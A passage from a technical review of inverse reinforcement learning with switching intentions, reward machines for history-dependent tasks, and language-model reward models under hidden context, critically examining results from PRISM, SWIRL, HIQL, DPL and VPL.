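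A longer memory requires more states. Pairing each of the 127 nodes with each possible previous node gives 127² = 16,129 states, a figure that Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) cite as a reason for their approach in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. But only 379 of these pairs can occur if, at each step, the mouse either moves to a neighbouring node or stays where it is. For histories of four nodes, 4,249 of about 260 million combinations can occur. Ke and colleagues fit histories of three and four nodes, which predicted held-out behaviour even better, while the inferred intentions hardly changed. The four-node version took two to three hours on a graphics processor.

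History didn't help on every dataset. In another one, mice wandered round an empty arena, and the records list their movements as types such as sniffing and grooming. Making the reward depend on the previous movement lowered the held-out score on this dataset. Ke and colleagues suggest that their preprocessing caused this, because they had merged repeated movements and dropped the rarer ones. One step back could therefore cover very different amounts of time.

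### PRISM's loop, with one update worked through

PRISM, the model of Sheng and colleagues, drops both the Markov chain and the fixed history window. A recurrent neural network reads the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary in 128 numbers. From this summary it calculates the probability of each intention:

reward = r_k(s, a), with k = zₜ,

P(zₜ = k) = f_k(φ₁, …, φₜ).

Here φₜ is the observation at step t, which in the labyrinth is the mouse's node and action. The network can learn to track any useful information from the past, such as how long ago the mouse was at the port, so nobody has to choose a history length.

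The learner needs to know how actions change the state, and someone has to choose the number of intentions, K. It starts with arbitrary rewards and network weights, then repeats three steps:

1. For every step of every trajectory, calculate the probability of each intention, given the network's output and the action taken.
2. Adjust the network so that its output moves closer to these probabilities.
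3. Refit each intention's reward, counting each step in proportion to the probability that it belongs to that intention.

In the first step, the probability of intention k is

w_k = f_k · π_k(a | s) / Σⱼ fⱼ · πⱼ(a | s),

where π_k(a | s) is the chance of taking action a under intention k. Suppose a mouse at a junction turns towards the water, with these invented numbers:

| Intention | Network's output f | Chance of this turn π | Product | Updated probability w |
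|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Home | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Explore | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 42% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.48 | 100% |

The update changes the most likely intention from explore to water. In the second step, training raises the network's output for water after a history like this one and lowers its outputs for the other two intentions.

In the third step, this turn counts as 0.56 of an observation for the water reward. Suppose the only other visit to the junction ended with a turn the other way and counts as 0.05. Then, under the water intention, the mouse turns towards the water about 92% of the time. As with tea and coffee, the difference in value between the two turns is the logarithm of the odds, about 2.4. The learner combines such differences from the whole maze into a set of equations for the rewards and solves them by least squares. The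 earlier formula for Q still links values to rewards, except that V is now the value of the best next action.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the network and the rewards can be fitted separately in this way without approximation, but the proof applies only to the likelihood. In the labyrinth, they also penalised the network for changing its output from one step to the next, so the smooth, coherent segments they report there are partly a result of the penalty.

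Unlike PRISM, HIQL and SWIRL also use what happens later to revise their estimates of earlier intentions. Suppose a Markov chain predicts the same 30%, 20% and 50% before the turn, and keeps each intention with a 90% chance per step. If the mouse also turns towards the water at the next junction, with the same action probabilities, the chance that it was already seeking water at the first junction rises from 56% to 73%. PRISM's calculation is simpler and takes time proportional to K instead of K², but this makes little difference in the labyrinth, where the step takes 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds that each round of fitting needs.

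### Is −0.65 better than −0.73?

PRISM recovered the same three intentions as SWIRL. Its water reward led mice from the entrance to the port, its home reward led them back, and its explore reward had no single target. Sheng and colleagues write that these match the modes found by both SWIRL and dynamic IRL. This isn't quite right for dynamic IRL, which found only water and home for the thirsty mice. Its explore map came from the other group of mice.

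The main numerical result is the held-out log-likelihood, which was −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. This means PRISM gave the mouse's actual action an average probability (geometric mean) of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 25% for a random guess among four actions.

These figures may not be comparable. PRISM's network receives the current action as part of φₜ, so its estimate of the intention can depend on the action being predicted. Suppose one intention always turns left and another always turns right. The network can then assign probability 1 to whichever intention matches the action in its input. Multiplying that output by the action's probability under each intention gives a perfect score, even though the model can't predict any turn in advance. Ke and colleagues avoid this by calculating SWIRL's score from intentions inferred only from earlier steps. Sheng and colleagues give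 no formula for their test score, so they may have corrected for the problem without mentioning it.

The comparison also used SWIRL with a history of two nodes, although longer histories had scored higher. A fair test would hide the current action from PRISM's network and compare PRISM with SWIRL at several history lengths. Without such a test, the difference of 0.08 is weak evidence that a recurrent network predicts mouse behavior better.

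### How many intentions does a mouse have?

Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the labyrinth, partly because they saw the score levelling off from four onwards and partly to match SWIRL. Their own table shows it still rising:

| Number of intentions | Labyrinth score | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.110 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.114 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.059 |
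| 5 | −0.546 | 0.041 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.024 |

The gains shrink after three intentions, but the fourth and fifth together add almost as much as the third. If the network can use the current action, more intentions also give it more ways to do so, so the score could rise even if the mice had only two goals.

The choice of network also matters. With three intentions, a transformer scored −0.871, no better than a model with a single reward, so it apparently learned no useful switching.

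Zhu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for every extra parameter, and chose two intentions for HIQL. By a rough calculation, the same criterion would select at least five for PRISM on the same behaviour. Each new intention in PRISM adds 127 × 4 = 508 rewards and about 129 network weights. With roughly 95,000 training steps, the penalty for these parameters is about 0.038 per step, while the fifth intention improves the training score by 0.044.

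The number of intentions therefore depends on the model and the data preparation as well as the mice. HIQL and dynamic IRL used short, similar trips, in which water and home may be the only goals, while SWIRL and PRISM used long stretches of varied movement. A model can also split a single goal into two intentions if one reward describes it poorly. "Water", "home" and "explore" are useful summaries of what the mice did, but the likelihood doesn't show that a mouse has exactly three motives.

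### A frustrated agent with a hidden counter

Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent whose true intentions they know. On a 5 × 5 grid, the agent heads for the far corner but may give up and return to the start. A hidden counter records how many times it has hit a barrier since it last switched goals. The agent's chance of switching is 15% after the first collision, 30% after the second and so on, up to 90%.

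HIQL's Markov chain can't represent this, because its switching probability doesn't depend on the number of collisions. PRISM's network takes the positions as input, so it can learn to count collisions. In the example shown, the estimated intention switches sharply after repeated collisions.

The table gives the average error in the value of the learned behaviour under each true reward, from 1,024 trajectories. Lower is better:

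| Model | Rewards | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Single reward, same fitting method | 1 | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 1 | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1 | 6.61 ± 0.00 | 6.76 ± 0.00 |

According to the paper's text, PRISM has the lowest error under both intentions, but in the table the single-reward model has a lower error under "goal". This would make sense if most of the agent's steps were towards the goal, because a single reward could then describe that intention well at the expense of the other. PRISM's advantage is under "abandon". Its average error over both intentions is 4.00, compared with 4.32 for HIQL and 4.40 for the single-reward model.

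PRISM's lead over HIQL is also small relative to the variation between test splits, even though the researchers designed the task so that a Markov chain would do poorly. They didn't include SWIRL, which can make a switch more likely in cells with a barrier. Including it would have shown whether the network's ability to count matters or whether knowing the agent's location is enough.

### Phases of a robot arm's work

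Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. An image network and a clustering algorithm reduced each camera frame to one of 2,048 states and each movement to one of 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that the researchers named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle".

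Nobody had labelled the phases beforehand, and the researchers judged them by looking at examples, without measuring agreement with human labels. They compared PRISM only with other versions of itself on these data. The score rose from −2.52 with one intention to −1.17 with four and −0.82 with six, and showed no sign of levelling off. The researchers stopped at four because further intentions produced segments too brief to name.

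The score may have the same problem here. If the network's input shows the gripper closing, it can easily select "grasp" and give that action a high probability.

Even if the phases are correct, they probably aren't changes in what the person wants. Someone moving a pot to a stove wants it there throughout, and a single reward for having the pot on the stove could explain the approach, the grasp and the carry, provided the state shows whether the gripper is holding the pot. A mouse that has drunk enough water, by contrast, no longer wants it. PRISM represents both cases as a switch between rewards, so the researcher has to decide whether a switch is a change of goal or a step towards the same one.

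### How much of this needs 119,000 steps?

The 238 labyrinth trajectories contain 119,000 steps, far more than a person would demonstrate for a robot. Ashwood and colleagues used about 4,000 decisions, but they say their method needs over a hundred trajectories. Five of their trajectories would contain about 100 decisions, fewer than there are nodes in the maze.

Much of this demand comes from learning a separate number for every place. With three intentions, PRISM has 3 × 127 × 4 = 1,524 rewards to estimate. If each intention's reward depended only on two hand-picked features, the distances to the port and to the entrance, PRISM would have only six weights to estimate.

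As Zhu and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations in their gridworld, HIQL's predictions came close to those of the true model, while dynamic IRL improved only slightly. Ke and colleagues scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions in SWIRL's simulated training data, and it still worked. This shows that SWIRL tolerates some errors in its data, but not that it can learn from only a few demonstrations.

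Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to learning about one individual. Nine mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the working spout changed once a mouse was choosing well. The state consisted of the mouse's last few choices and their outcomes. Each extra trial of history multiplies the number of states by four, so three trials give 64 states and five give 1,024. Held-out predictions were best with three trials, and longer histories led to overfitting.

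The researchers first fitted three intentions to all nine mice together, then used the result as the starting point for fitting each mouse. One intention was to stay with a spout that had just given water and leave one that hadn't. Mice chose correctly 86% of the time under this intention, compared with 64% and 56% under the other two. Each mouse completed at least seven sessions of about 87 trials, so its individual fit relied on roughly 600 or more of its own choices as well as data from the other mice.

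Recognising the current intention takes much less data than learning the rewards. Suppose the rewards are already known, and a mouse is equally likely to be seeking water or exploring and doesn't switch between the two. Using the probabilities from the earlier update, each turn towards the water multiplies the odds that the mouse is seeking water by 0.90/0.40 = 2.25. After three such turns, the probability that it is seeking water is about 92%.

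A learner could therefore learn the rewards from many mice and then use only a few steps to tell which reward applies now. Like the methods that learn from other tasks, it would still do poorly on a goal outside its training data, such as food in another dead end.

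## Tasks whose reward depends on what has already been done

A person who fetches coffee and then takes it to the office walks away from the office at first and towards it later. The person may have had the same goal throughout, to arrive at the office with coffee. If the learner keeps track of whether the person has the coffee, one fixed reward explains the whole trip. A switching model such as HIQL would instead explain it with two intentions.

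In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer such rewards from behaviour alone. They represent the reward as a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which events have happened and gives rewards that depend on them.

### A machine for fetching coffee

A reward machine has a few nodes, one of which is current at any time. Each state of the world has a label, such as "coffee", "office" or "nothing". When the person reaches a state, its label and the current node determine the reward and the next node.

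In one of Topper and colleagues' tasks, the person must also avoid stepping on decorations. The machine for this task has three nodes. Each entry below gives the next node and the reward:

| Current node | Coffee | Office | Decoration | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Has coffee, 0 | No coffee, 0 | Finished, 0 | No coffee, 0 |
| Has coffee | Has coffee, 0 | Finished, 1 | Finished, 0 | Has coffee, 0 |
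| Finished | Finished, 0 | Finished, 0 | Finished, 0 | Finished, 0 |

Suppose a corridor has three cells, with the coffee machine on the left, the office on the right and the person in the middle. If the person visits the office, gets coffee and then returns to the office, the first visit earns 0 and the second earns 1. As with the thirsty animal, adding the memory (here, the current node) to the state makes the reward depend only on the state, so standard planning methods work.

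The person's choice in the middle cell now depends on the node. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left first collects the reward on the third step, where it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Going right first delays the reward to the fifth step, where it is worth 0.66. Once the person has coffee, going right is worth 1 and going left 0.81. Topper and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational person and multiply these values by α = 50 before taking the exponential. This gives a 99.9% probability of going left without coffee and then right with it.

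A reward based only on the cell is the same on both visits to the middle, so it fits best when it makes both directions equally likely, as in the ten-day stove example. The record of ten such trips then has a probability of about one in a million, compared with about 99.5% with the machine.

### What no reward on present states can express

The coffee task requires different actions in the same cell. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that rewards defined on the current state also fail for some tasks in which the agent needs only the current state to choose every action.

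A simple example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, and the designer wants both to be optimal and all others to be worse. But if both are optimal, each action is a best action in each state, so using the same action in both states is also optimal.

Abel and colleagues also give the example "always move in the same direction", on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. If the agent sometimes slips in a random direction, so that it can end up in any cell, the same argument implies that all four directions would have to be optimal in every cell. Zigzagging would then be as good as going straight. Adding the agent's previous choice to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then be 1 for repeating that choice and 0 for changing it.

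Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a reward for a given task or determines that none exists. A designer who can list the acceptable policies could therefore use it to check in advance whether the state needs more memory.

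*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that these limits concern rewards on the same state space that describes the environment. Another way around some of them is to give each state several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that such rewards can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues doubted that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows quickly. With four labels there are 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of length 100, but the coffee machine reduces them to three nodes.

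### Searching through ten million machines

The learner in Topper and colleagues' method receives the state, the action and the labels so far at every step. For each candidate machine R, it runs the labels through the machine to find the node yᵢ at step i. It then computes Q, the value of each action under the best subsequent behaviour, and calculates how well the candidate explains the demonstrations D:

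P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ exp(αQ(sᵢ, yᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(αQ(sᵢ, yᵢ, a)).

This is the posterior, the probability of the machine given the demonstrations. The prior P(R) gives simple machines higher probability. Each entry in the machine's tables has a 3/4 chance of giving no reward and a 3/5 chance of staying in the same node. With three nodes and two possible rewards, changing a reward from 1 to 0 triples a machine's prior probability, and so does replacing a move to another node with staying in the same node.

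Three nodes, three events and two rewards already allow 3⁹ × 2⁹, or about 10 million, machines. Averaging them makes little sense, so Topper and colleagues look for the single best one by simulated annealing:

1. Start with a random machine.
2. Propose a new one by changing each entry with some probability, and at least one entry in total. (Changing exactly one at a time often left the search stuck.)
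3. Compute how probable the demonstrations are under the new machine.
4. Move to it with probability min(1, (likelihood ratio)^(1/T) × prior ratio), where T is the temperature.
5. Gradually lower T and the probability of changes, and keep the best machine found.

A high temperature lets the search accept worse machines and escape from dead ends. Suppose a candidate makes the demonstrations e¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable but has one more zero in its reward table, which triples its prior probability. In the coffee task, the search always accepts this candidate at the starting temperature of 100,000 and accepts it 11% of the time at the final temperature of 300. Standard annealing would also raise the prior ratio to the power 1/T. At the final temperature, this would reduce the ratio from 3 to 1.004, so the prior would hardly matter.

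The final choice uses the same tempered score. At a temperature of 300, the coffee task's 10,000 recorded steps count only as much against the prior as 33 steps would without tempering. The method therefore maximizes a flattened posterior, which gives simplicity much more weight than the formula above implies.

### Three errands on a grid

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three gridworlds. In the first, the agent has to reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it gets wet it has to dry off with a towel before charging. The second is the coffee task. In the third, one machine makes weak coffee, worth 1 at the office, and another makes strong coffee, worth 2. The learner planned with the inferred machine, and the researchers then measured its average true reward over 100 episodes:

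| | Recharge | Coffee | Two coffees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Steps in each | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines proposed per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Demonstrator's reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner could outperform the demonstrator because the demonstrator was noisy. In the coffee task, the learner recovered exactly the right machine. The other two machines it learned contained errors that didn't affect the scores.

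In the recharge task, the learner failed to infer that charging while wet earns nothing. The demonstrator rarely charged while wet, even in 1,000 demonstrations, and the best path didn't cross any water. On a grid where the best path did cross water, the robot would go to the charger without first drying off at the towel.

In the third task, stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee ends the task, but the machine represented it as only making the coffee weak. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot using this machine would step on a decoration, and so earn nothing, whenever that saved seven or more steps, because 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96 is less than 1.

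The table has no baseline. The only earlier method Topper and colleagues knew of for roughly this problem learns rewards of 0 or 1 and has to compare every pair of candidate machines. Its developers had used 930 candidates, and with millions it would have taken weeks or months. Topper and colleagues also didn't test a learner without memory on these grids, though they cite earlier evidence that such learners do badly on history-dependent rewards. The experiments therefore show that their method can work, but not how much better it is than the alternatives. The method also relies heavily on the researchers, who specify the events, the possible rewards and the number of nodes.

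### How many nodes the behaviour requires

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) requires only an upper limit on the number of nodes. The method looks for pairs of histories after which the person acts differently in the same state. In the corridor, the person in the middle cell usually goes left after "nothing" and right after "nothing, coffee, nothing". A node has only one policy for each cell, so these histories must lead to different nodes.

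A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions, then looks for a machine that separates every such pair, starting with one node and adding one at a time. Once it has found the nodes and the moves between them, an ordinary IRL method learns the rewards.

Shehab and colleagues proved that with |S| states and at most u nodes, histories of up to |S|u² labels are enough. In a longer history, the same combination of state, true node and learned node must occur twice. Cutting out the loop between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history with the same ending, so the longer one adds no information.

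For a 4 × 4 grid and four nodes, the bound is 256 labels. In a task of patrolling four rooms in order, histories of 6 labels were enough in practice. They produced 7,264 pairs, and the solver needed less than a second. It found six machines, all identical to the true machine except for the names of their nodes. A version with a hallway between the rooms, on a 3 × 3 grid, required histories of up to 9 labels.

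These results assume that the person follows the maximum-entropy model and that the learner knows their exact action probabilities after every history up to the required length. Even then, the learner can recover the machine only up to differences that never affect behaviour. In a block-stacking task, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step after finishing correctly, and 0 at every step after passing through a forbidden arrangement. In both cases its later actions don't change its reward, so it acts at random. The true machine has four nodes, but more than 1,000 four-node machines fit the behaviour, and so does a three-node machine. This smaller machine can use one node for both endings and account for their different values in the reward for reaching that node.

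Shehab and colleagues also applied a version for finite data to 200 trajectories, of 22 steps each, from the thirsty labyrinth mice. With a limit of two nodes, they found a single machine. It fits the pattern of seeking water first and then exploring or going home, which the switching models explain by a change of intention. The researchers chose the limit, so the result doesn't show that two nodes are enough to describe the mice's behavior.

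### A change of mind or a missing variable

An apparent change in someone's reward may therefore mean that the learner's state lacks a memory variable. In the corridor, recording whether the person has coffee doubles the number of states before the task ends from three to six, but the learner then has one fixed reward to estimate and no switching times. Every trip provides evidence about that reward, however long the person takes to get the coffee.

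An experimenter can test this explanation by handing the person a coffee at the start. If the reward depends on having coffee, the person goes straight to the office, but if it changes with time, they still go left first. If the person stops fetching coffee altogether one Monday, tracking whether they have coffee doesn't explain the change, so the reward itself may have changed.

A reward model with memory can also overfit. A state machine that moves to a new node at every step only counts steps, so it can reproduce any change in reward over time. The risk of overfitting is greatest when the list of events omits the one that the reward depends on.

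Suppose the learner has no label for coffee, so the left and middle cells are both labelled "nothing". A machine that counts labels and gives a reward at the office only after three "nothing"s then explains the trip in the three-cell corridor exactly as well as the true machine does. But if the coffee is one cell farther away, a robot using the counting machine takes one step left, turns round and arrives at the office without coffee.

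Shehab and colleagues prevent this with an optional rule that a label leading into a node can't also lead out of it. One "nothing" then leads to the same node as three in a row. Because the person behaves differently after these two histories, the solver finds no machine, and the designer can tell that the list is incomplete.

### When nobody knows which events matter

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labels together with the machine. The solver can assign any label to any cell, as long as the resulting machine separates all histories that lead to different behaviour. In the corridor, the coffee cell would need its own label, because visiting it changes what the person does next.

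This takes far more data. In the patrol task on the 4 × 4 grid, the method needed histories of up to 9 cells, which produced about 414 million pairs and took up almost 25 gigabytes. From a sample of these pairs, it grouped the 16 cells into the correct four rooms and recovered the machine, except for the names of the nodes and labels.

An active version starts with shorter histories and chooses which longer ones to ask about. It looks for pairs of histories that lead to the same node in half of the remaining candidate machines and to different nodes in the other half, so finding a difference in behaviour eliminates about half of the candidates. Starting from 1,152 candidates, with up to 250 pairs for each added step, it had found the correct machine in 29 of 30 trials by the time histories were 13 cells long. Choosing questions at random left an average of 378 candidates. The active version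 stored about 292,000 pairs and took half as long.

Answering each question requires the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after a particular history. A simulated expert can supply them, but a person would have to repeat each history many times. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution. The event that changes the reward must also be visible in the recorded states. If a phone call sends the person for coffee but the learner records only positions, trips with and without the call look the same until the person turns left, so the learner would treat the choice as random.

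Shehab and colleagues distinguish tasks that require memory because the reward depends on progress from situations in which people need memory because they can't observe everything. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) deals with the second kind. Its agents observe their rewards and learn a reward machine that divides a partially observable problem into parts they can solve without further memory.

Someone searching for their keys opens a drawer, finds it empty and doesn't open it again. As with the swapped tea and coffee labels, the person's belief about where things are has changed, but their reward hasn't. A learner that assumes the person knew where the keys were could instead infer a reward machine that rewards opening the drawer once. It would then predict that the person opens the drawer even after being told that the keys are in the car.

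## Language-model reward models when the context of a judgement is hidden

Unrecorded causes like the phone call are also a problem in chatbot training. A comparison record usually contains a request, two answers and which one someone chose, but not who chose, what instructions they had or what situation they imagined.

### Why developers pool the labels

A language-model reward model is a neural network that takes a request x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). If a labeller prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice:

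−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with a high reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

One person rarely supplies enough labels to train a reward model. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a reward model trained on a single user's comparisons needed over 500 of them to reach its full performance. Developers therefore combine labels from many people, often collected for several purposes. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, some labels record which answer is more helpful and others record which is less harmful.

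Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), pooling different users' preference data amounts to assuming a single user with the average preference of the population.

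### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when context is hidden, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any reward.

At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. If every pair of answers is equally common in the data, predicted wins rise with an answer's reward, so the answer with more wins must have the higher reward.

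Suppose 60% of labellers slightly prefer answer A, and 40% strongly prefer answer B:

| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A, no noise | Chance of choosing A, Bradley-Terry noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of labellers | 1 | 0 | 100% | 73% |
| 40% of labellers | 0 | 10 | 0% | about 0% |
| Everyone | 0.6 on average | 4.0 on average | 60% | 44% |

If all labellers report the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, although B's average value is 3.4 higher.

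This reversal depends on the assumption that labellers make no random errors once their context is fixed, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also make in their model. If each labeller instead follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own values, people with a weak preference often choose the other answer, so A wins only 44% of comparisons and B comes out ahead. Noise therefore carries some information about strength of preference, but it barely distinguishes between strong preferences, because a labeller who prefers B by 10 can hardly choose it more often than one who prefers it by 5. If the majority prefers A by more than about 1.6, A wins even with this noise, however much the minority prefers B.

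No method can recover the average values from noiseless comparisons alone. If the majority preferred A by 10 and the minority preferred B by 1, the labels would be the same. The averages are also meaningful only if a point is worth the same to both groups, which comparisons can't establish.

With more than two answers, the Borda count can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people ranking colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour scores a point each time a person ranks it above another colour. Red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people rank blue first.

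Everyone in this example ranks green just below red, so green works like a slightly worse copy of red. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the weaknesses that reward learning inherits from Borda. A reward model's ranking can therefore depend on which answers the developers included in the comparisons.

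People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who prefer blue claim to like red least, the scores become blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue wins.

Ordinary preference learning ranks answers by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. But average value is not always the better goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count gives those preferences less weight than averaging does.

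### A distribution of values for each answer

Their remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), learns a distribution of values for each answer in place of one number. In the mean-and-variance version, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s. If a labeller prefers a to b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The categorical version assigns probabilities to ten fixed values. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a random draw for a is higher than one for b, with ties counting as half.

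A simulation shows how comparisons can reveal the spread of an option's possible values. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number, while a higher one is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. Option 0.9 wins half its comparisons with both option 0.1 and option 0.7. No single value fits both results, so DPL gives option 0.9 a wide distribution. Ordinary preference learning gives option 0.9 the same reward as option 0.4, although the average value of option 0.9 is 0.9.

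With only A and B to compare, DPL doesn't correct the ranking, because A wins 60% of the time and the formula therefore requires a higher mean for A whatever the spreads are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't uniquely determine the mean and spread. For example, adding the same number to every mean doesn't change any prediction.

The proposed solution is to collect two more labels for each answer, which show how often its value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and two answers each exceed 1 half the time, so both have a mean of 1. If one exceeds 0 in 84% of cases and the other in 69%, their standard deviations are about 1 and 2.

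### Helpful answers and harmless answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, with the purpose of each label hidden. In the original data, a model could guess the purpose from the request, because most harmlessness labels were on requests meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite purpose.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scores the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people judged more helpful for an ordinary request.

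| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

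The cautious versions score an answer by the value it has only a 1% chance of falling below. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a safe refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal scores higher, at about −0.2 compared with −3.2.

The improvement comes from this caution, since both DPL models, when they ranked answers by mean score, preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. The cautious versions were also about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model.

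DPL can also indicate how much hidden context a dataset contains, using a measure called r². This is the variance of the answers' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within an answer's score distribution. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same model, because a value of 0.53 came from mixed labels in the first model and from harmlessness labels alone in the second.

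DPL can detect that people disagree about an answer, but not which side the current user is on. In the 60/40 example, a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy at most 60% of people, while one that is given each user's group can satisfy everyone.

### Inferring the user from a few answers

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, treat the user as a hidden variable z. Their method, VPL, resembles Yu and colleagues' PEMIRL, which infers a hidden context from a demonstration, but VPL uses a few comparisons. An encoder network reads a user's labelled comparisons C and returns a distribution q(z | C). A reward network r(s, z) then scores an answer s for that user. Training maximises

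E[log p(y | s_A, s_B, z)] − KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z)),

where y is the user's choice between s_A and s_B, and z is a random draw from q. The first term is the Bradley-Terry log-probability with the user-specific reward. The KL term measures how far q is from a standard distribution p(z), and it discourages the encoder from drawing strong conclusions that don't improve predictions. The only extra data VPL needs is a record of which labels came from the same person.

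The main language tests used simulated users. In the Pets data, two users agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed about the middle two. In the other datasets, each user judged answers by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. VPL received 1 to 4 labelled comparisons per user for Pets and 2 to 8 for the rest. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons:

| Method | Pets, disputed pairs | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | Two kinds, larger language model |
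|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| DPL | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| VPL | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

The researchers removed comparisons on which all users agreed. With two kinds of user, this left the ordinary model little chance of predicting well, but it also made the users easy to identify, because they disagreed on every remaining question and a single correct answer showed which one was present. VPL's remaining errors, about 25%, are therefore probably mostly mistakes about which answer is more helpful or honest. With four kinds of user, its lead over the ordinary model fell from 25 points to 8.

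VPL can also choose the questions whose answers would reveal most about z. In simulated control tasks, this halved the number of questions needed for the same performance.

Rewards for different users can also have very different scales, which disrupts training a single policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing an answer's reward with the average probability that the user prefers it to another answer, which is again a Borda count, but for one user.

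### Stating the criterion in words

In VPL, z describes the user and doesn't record the situation. Someone may want a short answer on a phone and a long one at a desk. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, make the context explicit by adding a written description c to the request. The loss for one label becomes

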